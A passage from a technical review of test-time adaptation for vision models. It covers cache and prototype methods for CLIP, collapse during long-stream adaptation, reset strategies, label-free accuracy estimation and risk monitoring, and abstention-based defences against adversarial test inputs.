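Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models*. They measured how tightly each dataset's features cluster around their class centres and found that TDA helped more where the clusters were tighter, with a correlation above 0.8. Features of the satellite images formed compact clusters, while those of the aircraft images were widely dispersed. One very large gain can strongly affect a correlation across so few datasets, but the result fits the cluster assumption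 behind earlier self-training.

### Mistakes in the cache

A cache built from pseudo-labels contains wrong entries. In *Mitigating Cache Noise in Test-Time Adaptation for Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the error rate of TDA's cache fell during use but never dropped below 20%. Liang and colleagues instead report that cached entries became less accurate as testing continued.

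The replacement rule could produce either result. After 1,000 inputs have been assigned to a class, a cache with three places holds the three that CLIP classified most confidently. If CLIP's most confident predictions are nearly always right, a longer stream leaves fewer errors in the cache. But if CLIP is confidently wrong about some kinds of image, a longer stream contains more of them, and they replace correct entries with slightly lower confidence. A wrong entry may stay permanently, since only a more confident one can replace it.

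Liang and colleagues add a vote to the filter. They build three versions of each class's text feature from different sets of phrases and classify the image with each version. If the three predictions differ, or if their majority differs from CLIP's original prediction, the method multiplies the image's entropy by a penalty. For example, a two-to-one vote that matches the original prediction raises the entropy by 41%. The votes aren't independent because all three use the same image feature and the same text encoder, so if one version misclassifies an image, the others may well do the same.

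Zhai and colleagues tried to make wrong entries less harmful. They store up to 12 features per class and treat each class as a bell curve with its own mean μ and a spread Σ shared by all classes. This gives a linear classifier with

weights w = Σ⁻¹μ and constant b = log p − ½ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

where p is the assumed share of inputs in the class. If Σ is the same in every direction and the shares are equal, the classifier reduces to choosing the nearest prototype. Otherwise, differences count for less in directions where features vary a lot within classes. A single wrong entry has less influence because the classifier uses averages over many entries.

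*Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) also models each class as a bell curve. Its method, ADAPT, has a closed-form solution that needs no training, and it can classify inputs one at a time or a whole test set together.

Zhai and colleagues set p to the same value for every class, which brings back the problem of uneven batches. Suppose A's features are centred on 6 and B's on 16, both with a standard deviation of 4, and 95% of inputs belong to B. Assuming equal shares puts the boundary at 11 and gives an error rate of 10.6%, compared with 3.1% for the boundary of 6.3 that the true shares would give. With the boundary at 11, more than two thirds of the inputs labelled A belong to B, and these would be candidates for A's cache.

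In 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *RADC*, replaced entropy with a risk score. Their method makes 63 altered copies of each image, keeps the tenth of all the views with the lowest entropy, and computes the mean and variance of their features. For each class c other than the predicted one, the risk is

r_c = m_c + ½v_c

Here m_c is the average score of class c minus that of the predicted class, and v_c estimates how much this difference varies between views. The method combines these values into R = log(1 + Σ exp(r_c)) and keeps the entries with the lowest R.

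With one rival class, a prediction that leads by 3 but has a variance of 4 gets R = 0.31. A prediction that leads by 2 but is the same in every view gets 0.13, and the lower score gives it priority. Predictions that change when the image is cropped or altered get a higher R, but a mistake that stays the same under every alteration can still get a low one. RADC also adds a second cache to reduce the influence of backgrounds on the prototypes. Its features give some extra weight to the parts of the image that match the predicted class.

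The table shows how much the main additions improved accuracy when tested separately.

| Study | Addition | Tested on | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Votes in the entropy filter | Ten datasets | 69.79% | 70.41% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Bell-curve class models | Flowers | 73.35% | 75.19% |
| Chen and colleagues | Two further caches | ImageNet | 72.47% | 72.64% |
| RADC | Risk score | Flowers, pets and cars | 70.94% | 73.09% |

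RADC's risk score has the largest effect, but it overlaps with the second cache. With that cache already in place, the risk score raised accuracy only from 73.22% to 73.55%. Liang and colleagues likewise gained more from adjusting the text features (1.12 points) than from the votes (0.62). Chen and colleagues added two caches, one for features that are both confident and close to the class centre and one for uncertain features. Adding only the cache of uncertain features to the basic cache lowered accuracy to 71.73%.

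The complete systems average up to 72.14% (RADC) and 72.61% (Chen and colleagues) on the ten datasets, compared with 63.58% for CLIP. These systems also process dozens of altered copies of each image and adjust the class representations with gradient steps. In one test, RADC took 11 times as long as CLIP. Chen and colleagues searched for the best weighting of their score's components on each dataset, which an operator without labels couldn't do.

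### Running prototypes instead of caches

Huang and colleagues' PTA keeps a running average of the features for each class instead of storing individual features. It updates these averages with every input, whereas a cache discards most inputs. The average for class c moves a fraction 1 − exp(−s/20) of the way towards the new feature, where s is CLIP's probability for that class. This fraction is 4.9% when s is 1 and 0.05% when s is 0.01.

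A confident mistake also loses influence over time. It enters the average with a weight of 4.9%, which falls to about 0.03% after 100 more confident inputs of the same class. In a cache, the mistake could keep its full weight indefinitely.

PTA averaged 69.38% on the ten datasets, higher than TDA's 67.97% and ADAPT's 68.74%. A cache becomes large and slow to search on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. PTA processed 81.8 ImageNet images per second, compared with 89.3 for unadapted CLIP, 44.6 for TDA and 12.9 for ADAPT.

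PTA depends on including CLIP's text features in its prototypes. When Huang and colleagues gave them no weight, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.10%, the level of random guessing. A weight of only 0.0001 restored it to 70.12%, but a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 68.00% because the images then had less influence on the prototypes.

Uneven streams reduced accuracy only slightly. Huang and colleagues sorted the inputs so that classes arrived one after another, which would badly distort batch normalisation statistics. PTA averaged 67.5% over the ten datasets and ImageNet, down from 67.8% on a more mixed stream. TDA fell from 67.7% to 66.6%, still above CLIP's 65.1%. A class's average depends mainly on its own inputs, so the absence of other classes matters less. However, Huang and colleagues used a step size about 50 times smaller than usual for all the uneven streams, and an operator would need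 to know in advance that the smaller step size was needed.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether early mistakes spoil the prototypes, by moving images that CLIP had misclassified with more than 80% confidence to the start of the stream. Overall accuracy stayed between 69.8% and 69.9%. They credit the soft weighting, which avoids committing to one label. Fading seems at least as good an explanation, since a confidently misclassified image still gives nearly all its weight to the wrong class. They averaged accuracy over the entire stream, so the test reveals little about how PTA performs right after a run of errors.

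### Are these updates safer?

Freezing the features does prevent some kinds of damage. Class representations are few and small, so an operator can save them regularly and restore an earlier version instantly. Rescaling features to length 1 also stops a single extreme input from moving a prototype far. Old and new features also remain comparable. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* that stored prototypes become misleading once the network that produced them changes. Methods that use prototypes to guide updates of the whole network, such as *BP-TTA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), therefore have to keep the prototypes up to date.

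A cache can also store mistakes, which mostly affect inputs that resemble them. If it stores a wolf under "dog", later wolves that look like it get a higher score for "dog", including some that CLIP alone would have classified correctly. If the cache holds three images per class, that wolf also makes up a third of the visual evidence for "dog". An image with low entropy isn't necessarily typical of its class, because entropy depends on how well the image matches the text, not on how closely it resembles other images of the class.

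Letting old evidence fade removes such mistakes, but it also makes an average easier for an attacker to move, as it did in the simple anomaly detectors. Researchers have since attacked adapting caches and prototypes directly. Huang and colleagues warn that, even without an attacker, running prototypes can absorb misleading patterns from local traffic and may adapt slowly to abrupt shifts.

Restoring old prototypes helps only after someone has noticed a problem, and it doesn't correct predictions that users have already received. Iwasawa and Matsuo point out that a model using T3A can change at any time, so its operators can't test its behaviour thoroughly in advance, including whether it treats people fairly. For sensitive uses, they suggest updating the model offline, which would let operators test each new version before anyone relies on it.

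## Failure on long streams and the search for warning signs, 2022 to 2026

A deployed model may run for months, but the usual test of continual adaptation on ImageNet-C has only 75,000 images, or about 1,170 batches of 64. Even with no attacker, several methods that do well on this test end up less accurate than a frozen model when the stream is much longer.

Researchers use the word "collapse" for two kinds of failure. Hoang and colleagues mean that the model stops predicting classes that are still present. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, mean that its accuracy falls below that of the original, unadapted model. The two usually occur together, but it is clearer to call only the first "collapse" and the second "falling below the frozen model".

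### How collapse builds up

In the two-class example, suppose the model gives an input at x the label B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(x − b)), where b is the boundary, initially at 5. It adapts by moving b to lower the entropy of its predictions, as Tent does with its own parameters. Each input then pushes the boundary away from itself with strength

|x − b| × p(1 − p)

Suppose a shift puts a third of class A's inputs at 4 and two thirds at 6. The model wrongly labels the inputs at 6 as B, giving that label a probability of 73%. At first each input pushes the boundary equally hard, but twice as many push it down as up. With a step size of 1, the first batch moves the boundary from 5 to 4.93. The inputs at 6 are now further from it, so the model is more confident in their wrong label. The inputs at 4 are closer to it, so they push it up less strongly.

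The eleventh batch moves the boundary twice as far as the first did, taking it past 4. The model now labels all of A's inputs B, including the third of them it originally got right, and gives the inputs at 6 an 89% probability of being B. Genuine B inputs don't prevent this. The model is already sure of them, so they barely move the boundary, and they move it in the same direction as the mislabelled inputs do.

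The average entropy of A's inputs falls from 0.58 to 0.46 along the way, as it would if adaptation were succeeding. Boudiaf and colleagues saw this in a real network when they minimised entropy on a stream with little variety within each batch. The network collapsed at two of the three learning rates they tried, but the entropy curves did not show which two. Identifying them required measuring accuracy, which takes labels.

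Collapse isn't inevitable. Press and colleagues analysed a toy network with one batch normalisation layer and one linear layer, trained with Tent's loss. Depending on the noise in the data, its accuracy either levelled off at a high value or rose for a while and then collapsed.

### Small, sorted and mixed batches

Small batches represent the data less reliably. If two classes are equally common, about 11% of batches of 10 contain at least eight inputs of one class. With batches of 64, a split that uneven almost never happens. Smaller batches also mean more updates for the same number of inputs, and so more chances for errors to build up.

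In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested Tent on 20 repetitions of ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. A frozen network classified 36.2% of images correctly. Tent classified 36.4% correctly with batches of 64, but only 17.4% with batches of 10. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* ran shorter tests of Tent on CIFAR-10-C and found that batch size made a large difference between 1 and 16 and much less above 16. Larger batches did not help against the hardest kinds of noise.

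Inputs also tend to arrive in runs dominated by one class. Huang and colleagues, who developed BP-TTA, give the example of a self-driving car that sees mostly other cars on a motorway and mostly pedestrians in residential streets. Such runs cause two separate problems, according to *NOTE* (2022). Normalising a batch from one class removes some of the differences that identify the class, and training with an objective such as entropy minimisation uses an unbalanced mix of classes.

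A correction that works for each shift alone can fail when a batch mixes them. Suppose half of the inputs in the two-class example stay the same and half move by +12. Class A is now at 0 and 12, and class B at 10 and 22. Normalising with the batch's own mean puts the boundary at 11, so the model mislabels the A inputs at 12 and the B inputs at 10, which are half of the total. If the two halves came in separate batches, the model would label every input correctly.

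### Averaged teachers and restored weights

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, designed a method called CoTTA for data that keep changing. It runs two copies of the network. The student trains on the teacher's soft pseudo-labels, and after each update the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

teacher' = 0.999 × teacher + 0.001 × student

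An average over many versions of a network is often more accurate than the latest version, so the teacher should make fewer mistakes than the student. When the original network is unsure about an image, the teacher also averages its predictions over several altered copies of that image. CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the student's weights to their original values at every step.

The teacher's original weights fade in the same way as the starting point of a moving prototype with a step size of 0.001. They still make up 31% of the teacher after the 1,170 batches of the usual test, but less than a billionth after 20 repetitions. A short test therefore gives little evidence of how the teacher behaves once its original weights have faded. Random restoration slows the drift by returning each weight to its original value about once every 1,000 updates, but the student then trains those weights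 again on labels from a teacher that has itself drifted.

Sójka and colleagues isolated the teacher's effect by using CoTTA's training loss without its other safeguards. They compared the usual moving teacher with one that kept its original weights. CCC, in the last column, is a long benchmark of changing corruptions.

| Accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
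| Moving teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

The student can still learn from a frozen teacher because the two networks receive differently altered versions of each image. The teacher makes mistakes too, but the student's errors can't make the teacher worse.

A frozen teacher can also limit the student's accuracy. With batches of 64, the full CoTTA method scored 52.8% on the repeated ImageNet-C with its moving teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. Even with the moving teacher, the number of images that CoTTA got wrong and the original network got right grew with each repetition. In a run of 100 repetitions, a version with an even slower teacher was ahead of the frozen-teacher version after 20 repetitions but later fell well behind it.

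Much of the frozen teacher's success may also come from batch normalisation, because both copies of the network use fresh statistics. Replacing only these statistics gave an average accuracy of 46.4% over five long benchmarks with batches of 64. When Sójka and colleagues added a frozen teacher to four published methods, only one beat that figure, with 50.4%. Freezing the teacher therefore prevents most of the damage, but the training itself often adds little.

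Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, instead make the teacher follow the student quickly when a batch's predictions have low entropy and slowly when they have high entropy. On 75,000 corrupted images, they found that wrong pseudo-labels tended to have higher entropy. In a collapse, though, wrong predictions become confident, which would make the teacher follow the student more quickly. Their method therefore restores the teacher's original weights if the entropy falls below a set threshold.

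### Balanced memories and filtered inputs

NOTE deals with streams sorted by class. It corrects the normalisation and trains on a small memory of past inputs instead of on each batch as it arrives. These inputs are spread evenly over time and over the predicted classes. When the memory is full, a new input from a rare class replaces one from the most common class.

When the data change quickly, the inputs in memory are out of date. BP-TTA therefore starts from the current batch, drops the least confident inputs of overrepresented classes, and takes inputs from memory only for classes with too few. But both methods use the model's own predictions to measure class balance. After the sudden +6 shift in the two-class example, the model labels every input B. The only A inputs the memory can then supply are from before the shift, although half of the stream still belongs to A.

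Other methods try to keep bad inputs out of the update. EATA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues published in 2022, skips inputs whose entropy H is above a threshold H₀, set at 40% of the maximum. It also skips inputs whose predictions resemble the average of earlier predictions, so that a long run of similar images doesn't dominate. Each remaining input gets a weight of exp(H₀ − H), which means that an input with an entropy of 0.5 counts about seven times as much as one with 2.5. Finally, EATA adds a penalty

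λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

where θ_i is a parameter, θ_i⁰ its original value, and F_i an estimate of how much the original model's predictions depend on it.

SAR, which the same group published in 2023, keeps the entropy filter but changes the update step. It first moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the parameters it started from. This favours flat regions of the loss, where a noisy update does less harm. SAR also restores the original parameters if the running average of the entropy gets suspiciously low.

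Entropy filters work to the extent that wrong predictions are uncertain. In the example of the moving boundary, a filter that excluded predictions below 75% confidence would have kept out the mislabelled inputs at 6 and prevented the collapse. If the filter had admitted predictions at 73% confidence, those inputs would have gained weight with every batch.

### Periodic resets

Press and colleagues suspected that existing benchmarks were too short to show whether these safeguards worked. They built CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions), in which each run has 7.5 million images. Every image has two kinds of corruption, and one gradually fades while the other grows. To keep the difficulty constant, they measured a standard network's accuracy on more than 463 million corrupted images and chose combinations on which it scored about 34%, 17% or 2%. Each difficulty level has nine runs, which differ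 in the speed and order of the changes.

They compared the published methods with a very simple one, RDumb. It uses EATA's filters but not its penalty, and restores the original parameters after every 1,000 updates. The table gives average accuracies for ResNet-50. The first column shows results on an older benchmark of 750,000 images, which presents the ImageNet-C corruptions one after another.

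| Method | Older benchmark | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Test-batch statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty (ETA) | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

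ETA scored better than EATA on the older benchmark but was almost useless on the medium level of CCC. CoTTA did worse than the frozen model on all three levels. EATA was the only published method that updates parameters to beat the frozen model on every level, and the only one to beat normalising each batch with only its own statistics.

Resets work because ETA adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. On corruptions set aside for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A model reset every 1,000 updates is therefore near its best accuracy most of the time. The exact interval mattered little within a broad range. Accuracy on the tuning data was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 updates and 46.4% with resets every 2,000, but 42.1% with resets every 125.

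The results for vision transformers were less uniform. On the medium level, a widely used transformer scored 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb. On the hard level, another transformer scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb. Resets limit how long an error can last, but adaptation with resets can still do worse than no adaptation.

### Hidden tuning

Researchers often use test labels to choose a method's learning rate and number of update steps, which an operator without labels can't do. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, which introduced a benchmark called TTAB. They compared ten methods and reported three main difficulties:

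- Good settings are very hard to choose, because each update carries over. A learning rate that suits the current batch also changes the model that receives the next one, so an operator can't tune for each batch separately.
- A method's benefit depends heavily on the network it starts from. Comparisons that use different networks may therefore credit the method for the quality of the network.
- Even with the best settings, no method coped with all the common types of shift.

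*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) tested ways of choosing an adaptation method's settings without labels from the new data. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-R, even the more reliable ways gave much lower accuracy than choosing the settings with test labels. The ranking of the adaptation methods could also change depending on how their settings were chosen. A published comparison that used test labels may therefore favour a method that performs worse than the alternatives for an operator without labels.

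The learning rate can matter more than the choice of method. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied CoTTA's learning rate by ten, its accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C fell from 52.8% to 4.1%. In 2021, Rusak and colleagues had recommended tuning on the ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for that purpose and using the same settings on every other dataset. They also found that very simple methods could match sophisticated ones if properly tuned.

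Separate research groups can also get very different results for the same method. On the hard level of CCC, Press and colleagues measured 8.7% for EATA. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured 0.8%, below the frozen model's 1.3%. Hoang and colleagues designed PeTTA to prevent collapse. On CCC streams where the frozen network scored about 17%, Lim and colleagues measured 22.6% for PeTTA and Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4%, so two papers from the same year disagree on whether PeTTA is better than no adaptation.

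### Resets in 2026

RDumb, which resets the model at fixed intervals, remains hard to beat. On the five long benchmarks of Sójka and colleagues, it had the highest average accuracy with batches of 64 (53.3%). With batches of 10, it averaged 46.2%, slightly behind EATA (47.6%) and the best method with a frozen teacher (48.8%).

Fixed resets also have obvious weaknesses, because they can discard useful adaptation just before it is needed or come long after the model has collapsed. Lim and colleagues reset the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. For each batch, they average the scores over all inputs, turn the averages into probabilities p̄_c, and compute

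C = Σ p̄_c log p̄_c

which is the negative of an entropy. With 1,000 classes, C ranges from −6.9 for a perfectly even spread to 0 for a single class. If it rises above its own running average, the method restores the original weights in the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The further C is above the average, the more layers it restores.

They added fixed and adaptive resets to several existing methods. These accuracies are averaged over the three levels of CCC, where a frozen model scores 17.3%.

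| Base method | No added resets | Fixed resets | Adaptive resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 20.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| EATA | 29.8% | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| ROID | 34.3% | 35.1% | 38.8% |
| PeTTA | 21.8% | 21.7% | 23.4% |

For ROID, which also keeps blending in the original weights, fixed resets raised accuracy by less than a point on average. When Lim and colleagues made the corruption change irregularly, fixed resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on one hard stream, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%. The full method also includes a penalty that preserves important weights across resets, but the timing and extent of the resets contributed most. Lim and colleagues tuned the method on a small part of a hard CCC stream, which may explain some of its advantage on CCC.

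*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the entropy of its predictions departs sharply from its recent average. On the medium level of CCC, this raised average accuracy from 41.6% to 44.2%. About three quarters of the gain came from the streams that changed fastest. The result agrees with the larger comparison but is weaker evidence, because the paper is short and reports its improvement inconsistently.

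### What unlabelled inputs can show

An adaptive reset needs a warning sign, and some candidates appear too late. Press and colleagues found that entropy minimisation makes a network's weights grow continually, but they grew rapidly only after accuracy had collapsed. The concentration measure of Lim and colleagues did better. On a hard stream with evenly mixed classes, its correlation with accuracy was 0.88 in absolute value.

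The reset trigger can't distinguish a collapsed model from a stream that really does contain few classes. Lim and colleagues accept this, and argue that a false alarm does little harm because training on such a skewed batch would bias the model anyway. In one experiment, a more sensitive trigger caused more false alarms and still improved accuracy. The trigger is a reasonable way to decide when to reset a model, but it doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

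Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, showed that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs under an arbitrary shift. When the model in the two-class example labels every input in the clumps at 6 and 16 as B, its accuracy is 50% if both classes moved by 6, 100% if A disappeared and B split into two groups, and 0% if every input belongs to A.

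More generally, suppose an estimator worked for every classifier and every shift. Someone could change a classifier's answer for one small group of inputs and see whether the estimated accuracy rose. Repeating this for every group and every possible answer would reveal all the correct labels. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data, and every estimator has to assume something about the shift.

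Garg and colleagues' own estimator assumes that confidence keeps roughly the same relation to correctness when the data shift. It uses labelled source data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the model's error rate. If the model gets 10% of source inputs wrong, the threshold is set so that 10% of them fall below it. If 35% of production inputs then fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 65%. Applying this estimator to a model that is updated by minimising entropy would be risky, because that training raises confidence whether or not the predictions improve.

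### Disagreement as an estimate of error

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's accuracy while the model adapts. It runs each input through the network several more times with dropout, which randomly switches off units. The estimated error is the share of these runs that disagree with the model's normal prediction.

Suppose that 80% of the dropout runs label an input as a cat, and that 80% of all such inputs really are cats. If the normal prediction is "cat", a random dropout run disagrees with it 20% of the time, and the prediction is also wrong 20% of the time. The disagreement rate equals the error rate whenever the dropout runs are calibrated like this on average. After a shift, nobody can check that calibration without labels.

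The assumption fails in a collapse, because a model that confidently assigns every input to one class does so with or without dropout. Disagreement would be close to zero, and the estimated accuracy close to 100%. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement by a factor that grows as the batch's average prediction becomes concentrated on fewer classes. On average, its estimates were 19.8 percentage points closer to the true accuracy than those of the methods it was compared with. But the correction relies on the same ambiguous sign as the adaptive resets, so AETTA can underestimate the accuracy of a model that is working well if the stream contains only a few classes.

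### Betting against the absence of a shift

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, test for a change in the entropy of the model's predictions instead of estimating its accuracy. They first record the entropies of the original model's predictions on source data, which requires no labels. For each production input, they then compute u, the share of source entropies lower than that of the new prediction. Without a shift, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

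An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that this is no longer true. After each input, the wealth becomes

wealth' = wealth × (1 + ε(u − ½))

where the gambler chooses ε, between −2 and 2, before seeing u. If there is no shift, u averages ½, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 to at most 1%, however long the stream runs. If a shift makes the model less certain and u is now always 0.7, a gambler with ε = 1 gains 20% per input and passes 100 after 26 inputs.

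The method also uses the gambler's record of bets to estimate the entropy each input would have had without the shift, and trains the model towards that value. It makes little change when the entropies already look normal. This removes one cause of collapse, since Tent always pushes entropy towards zero and so keeps making the model more confident.

The guarantee covers false alarms about entropy, and assumes that the source sample is representative and that inputs don't arrive in runs. It doesn't cover accuracy. If the two classes swapped places, with A at 10 and B at 0, every prediction would be wrong, but the entropies would be unchanged and the gambler would win nothing.

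### Monitoring the risk

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) treats adaptation as a temporary measure and proposes a monitor to help operators decide when to take the model offline. The monitor compares the model's risk, such as its error rate, on production inputs with its risk on labelled source data. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the production risk exceeds an upper bound on the source risk by more than a tolerance the operator sets.

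The bounds are confidence sequences, which hold throughout the stream with a chosen probability. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a single check, so an operator who checked it after every batch would eventually get a false alarm by chance.

With production labels, the monitor could count errors directly. Without them, it has to use the model's uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the errors:

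share of errors ≥ share of uncertain predictions − share of predictions that are uncertain but right

Suppose 40% of predictions are now uncertain, and 12% of predictions on source data were uncertain but correct. If that second share has not grown, at least 28% of predictions are now wrong. But a shift might make the model uncertain about many inputs that it still gets right, and the monitor can't detect this. Schirmer and colleagues therefore have to assume that uncertainty remains informative enough about errors after the shift and the updates.

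Under that assumption, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, but the monitor can still miss failures. If a model becomes confidently wrong, the share of uncertain predictions falls, and so does the lower bound on its errors. Collapse under entropy minimisation is a failure of this kind, so the monitor is least dependable for entropy-minimising methods, which most need monitoring.

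### Buying a few labels

Even a small number of labels removes this ambiguity. Whatever the type of shift, if an operator labels 400 randomly chosen production inputs, the model's accuracy on them will usually be within five percentage points of its true accuracy, as long as the model and the data don't change much in the meantime.

Active test-time adaptation uses labels for training instead. Most earlier methods request one to three labels per batch. WISE-ATTA, by Huzaifa and colleagues, first chooses which batches to request a label for. It favours batches in which unusually many predictions are confident, assuming that the model is then stable enough to learn from a correction. Within such a batch, it requests a label for the input whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly averaged copy of the model. The labelled input updates the last layer, while entropy minimisation continues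 to update the normalisation layers.

They tested it on one continuous stream of ImageNet-C images in batches of 64. EATTA and HILTTA are earlier active methods.

| Method | Labels per batch | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0 | 70.9% |
| CoTTA | 0 | 69.8% |
| SAR | 0 | 60.7% |
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6% |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% |

At half a label per batch, choosing which batches to label reduced the error by 0.7 points compared with spreading the same number of labels evenly, which gave an error of 54.9%.

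The first few labels seem to help most, but comparing WISE-ATTA only with its own label-free version overstates their benefit. On drawings of ImageNet objects, one label for every five batches cut a vision transformer's error from 66.8%, the result for WISE-ATTA without labels, to 59.1%. In the same study, ETA reached 59.4% without labels, just by filtering its inputs. On ImageNet-R with ResNet-50, the error was 53.9% for WISE-ATTA with one label every five batches and 54.0% for ETA. With a label in every batch, WISE-ATTA's error was two to three percentage points lower than ETA's in both tests.

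With one label per five batches, Huzaifa and colleagues also tried skipping the update for every batch without a label. This removed four fifths of the updates but raised the average error only from 55.7% to 55.8%, so those updates had contributed almost nothing.

These experiments assume that each label arrives immediately. When labels came 200 batches late, the ResNet's error on the drawings rose only from 64.6% to 66.2%, but the transformer's rose from 58.0% to 93.0%. By then the model had changed so much that the old corrections could do serious harm. A service that handles 100 images per second receives 200 batches (12,800 images) in about two minutes.

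## Joint prediction as a defence and as a target, 2020 to 2024

A batch of unlabelled inputs can reveal an attack that would be invisible in any single input. Suppose a spammer finds one image that a filter gets wrong and resends it thousands of times with tiny changes. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, but together they form a cluster much denser than anything in the training data. In 2020 and 2021, researchers proposed several defences that learn from the test inputs. Other researchers soon broke most of these defences. In 2023, one group showed that joint prediction also lets an attacker change the predictions for other people's inputs.

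### Abstaining on suspicious inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies which guarantees are possible for a classifier when the test inputs can be anything. In this setting, the learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows h, the training data and the learner's algorithm then replaces any number of the n test inputs. The learner receives the altered test set without labels, classifies some of the inputs and abstains on the rest.

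The learner must be able to abstain because some inputs lie too far from the training data for anyone to predict their labels. It also needs to see the whole test set, because an attacker can submit many copies of one input that the learner misclassifies, and a rule that judges each input separately would accept them all.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two shares are both at most

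ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

One is the share of the altered test set that the learner mislabels, and the other is the share of the original test set, before the attacker's changes, on which it would abstain. The learner therefore mislabels few inputs and rarely abstains on those the attacker left unchanged, though it may abstain on any number of altered ones.

The number d is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of points to which the family can give every possible combination of labels. In the two-class example, each boundary has A below it and B above it. The VC dimension is 1, because no such boundary can label the lower of two points B and the higher one A. With δ = 1%, ε is 5.4% for 10,000 labelled examples and 2.9% for 40,000, so halving the bound takes about four times as much data. Without a shift, it would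 take about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, when the data may shift, no algorithm can do much better than the fourfold increase for some families.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains h to make no mistakes on the labelled examples.
2. It searches the family for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible. At the start, all test inputs count as accepted.
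3. If h and c disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, Rejectron abstains wherever they disagree and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

This limits mistakes because the correct rule is one of the candidates for c. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test set, the correct rule would disagree with it there, and Rejectron would not stop. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example. Unaltered test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it abstains on few of them.

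After the sudden +6 shift in the two-class example, A's inputs are at 6 and B's at 16. Boundaries at 5 and 8 both fit the training data but classify the inputs at 6 differently, so Rejectron abstains on those, which are half of the inputs, and labels the inputs at 16 correctly.

The guarantee assumes that one rule in the family is right on both the training and the test inputs. If the shift were +12, A's inputs would move to 12. Every boundary that fits the training data lies below 10 and would assign these inputs to B, so Rejectron would mislabel them without abstaining. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If the best classifier in the family gets 2% of inputs wrong, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions both stay below 5%.

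The result is still strong because Ben-David and Urner had shown that learning under covariate shift can require an impossible amount of data, and Goldwasser and colleagues avoided that requirement by letting the learner abstain.

They tested the idea on handwritten letters. Half of the test set was ordinary letters, and the other half was thousands of copies of eight letters that the classifier had got wrong, each copy with one pixel slightly changed. A simplified version of the method trained a second classifier to tell test letters from training letters, and abstained on letters that clearly came from the test set. It made few mistakes and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides when to abstain without looking at the test set, got the copies wrong.

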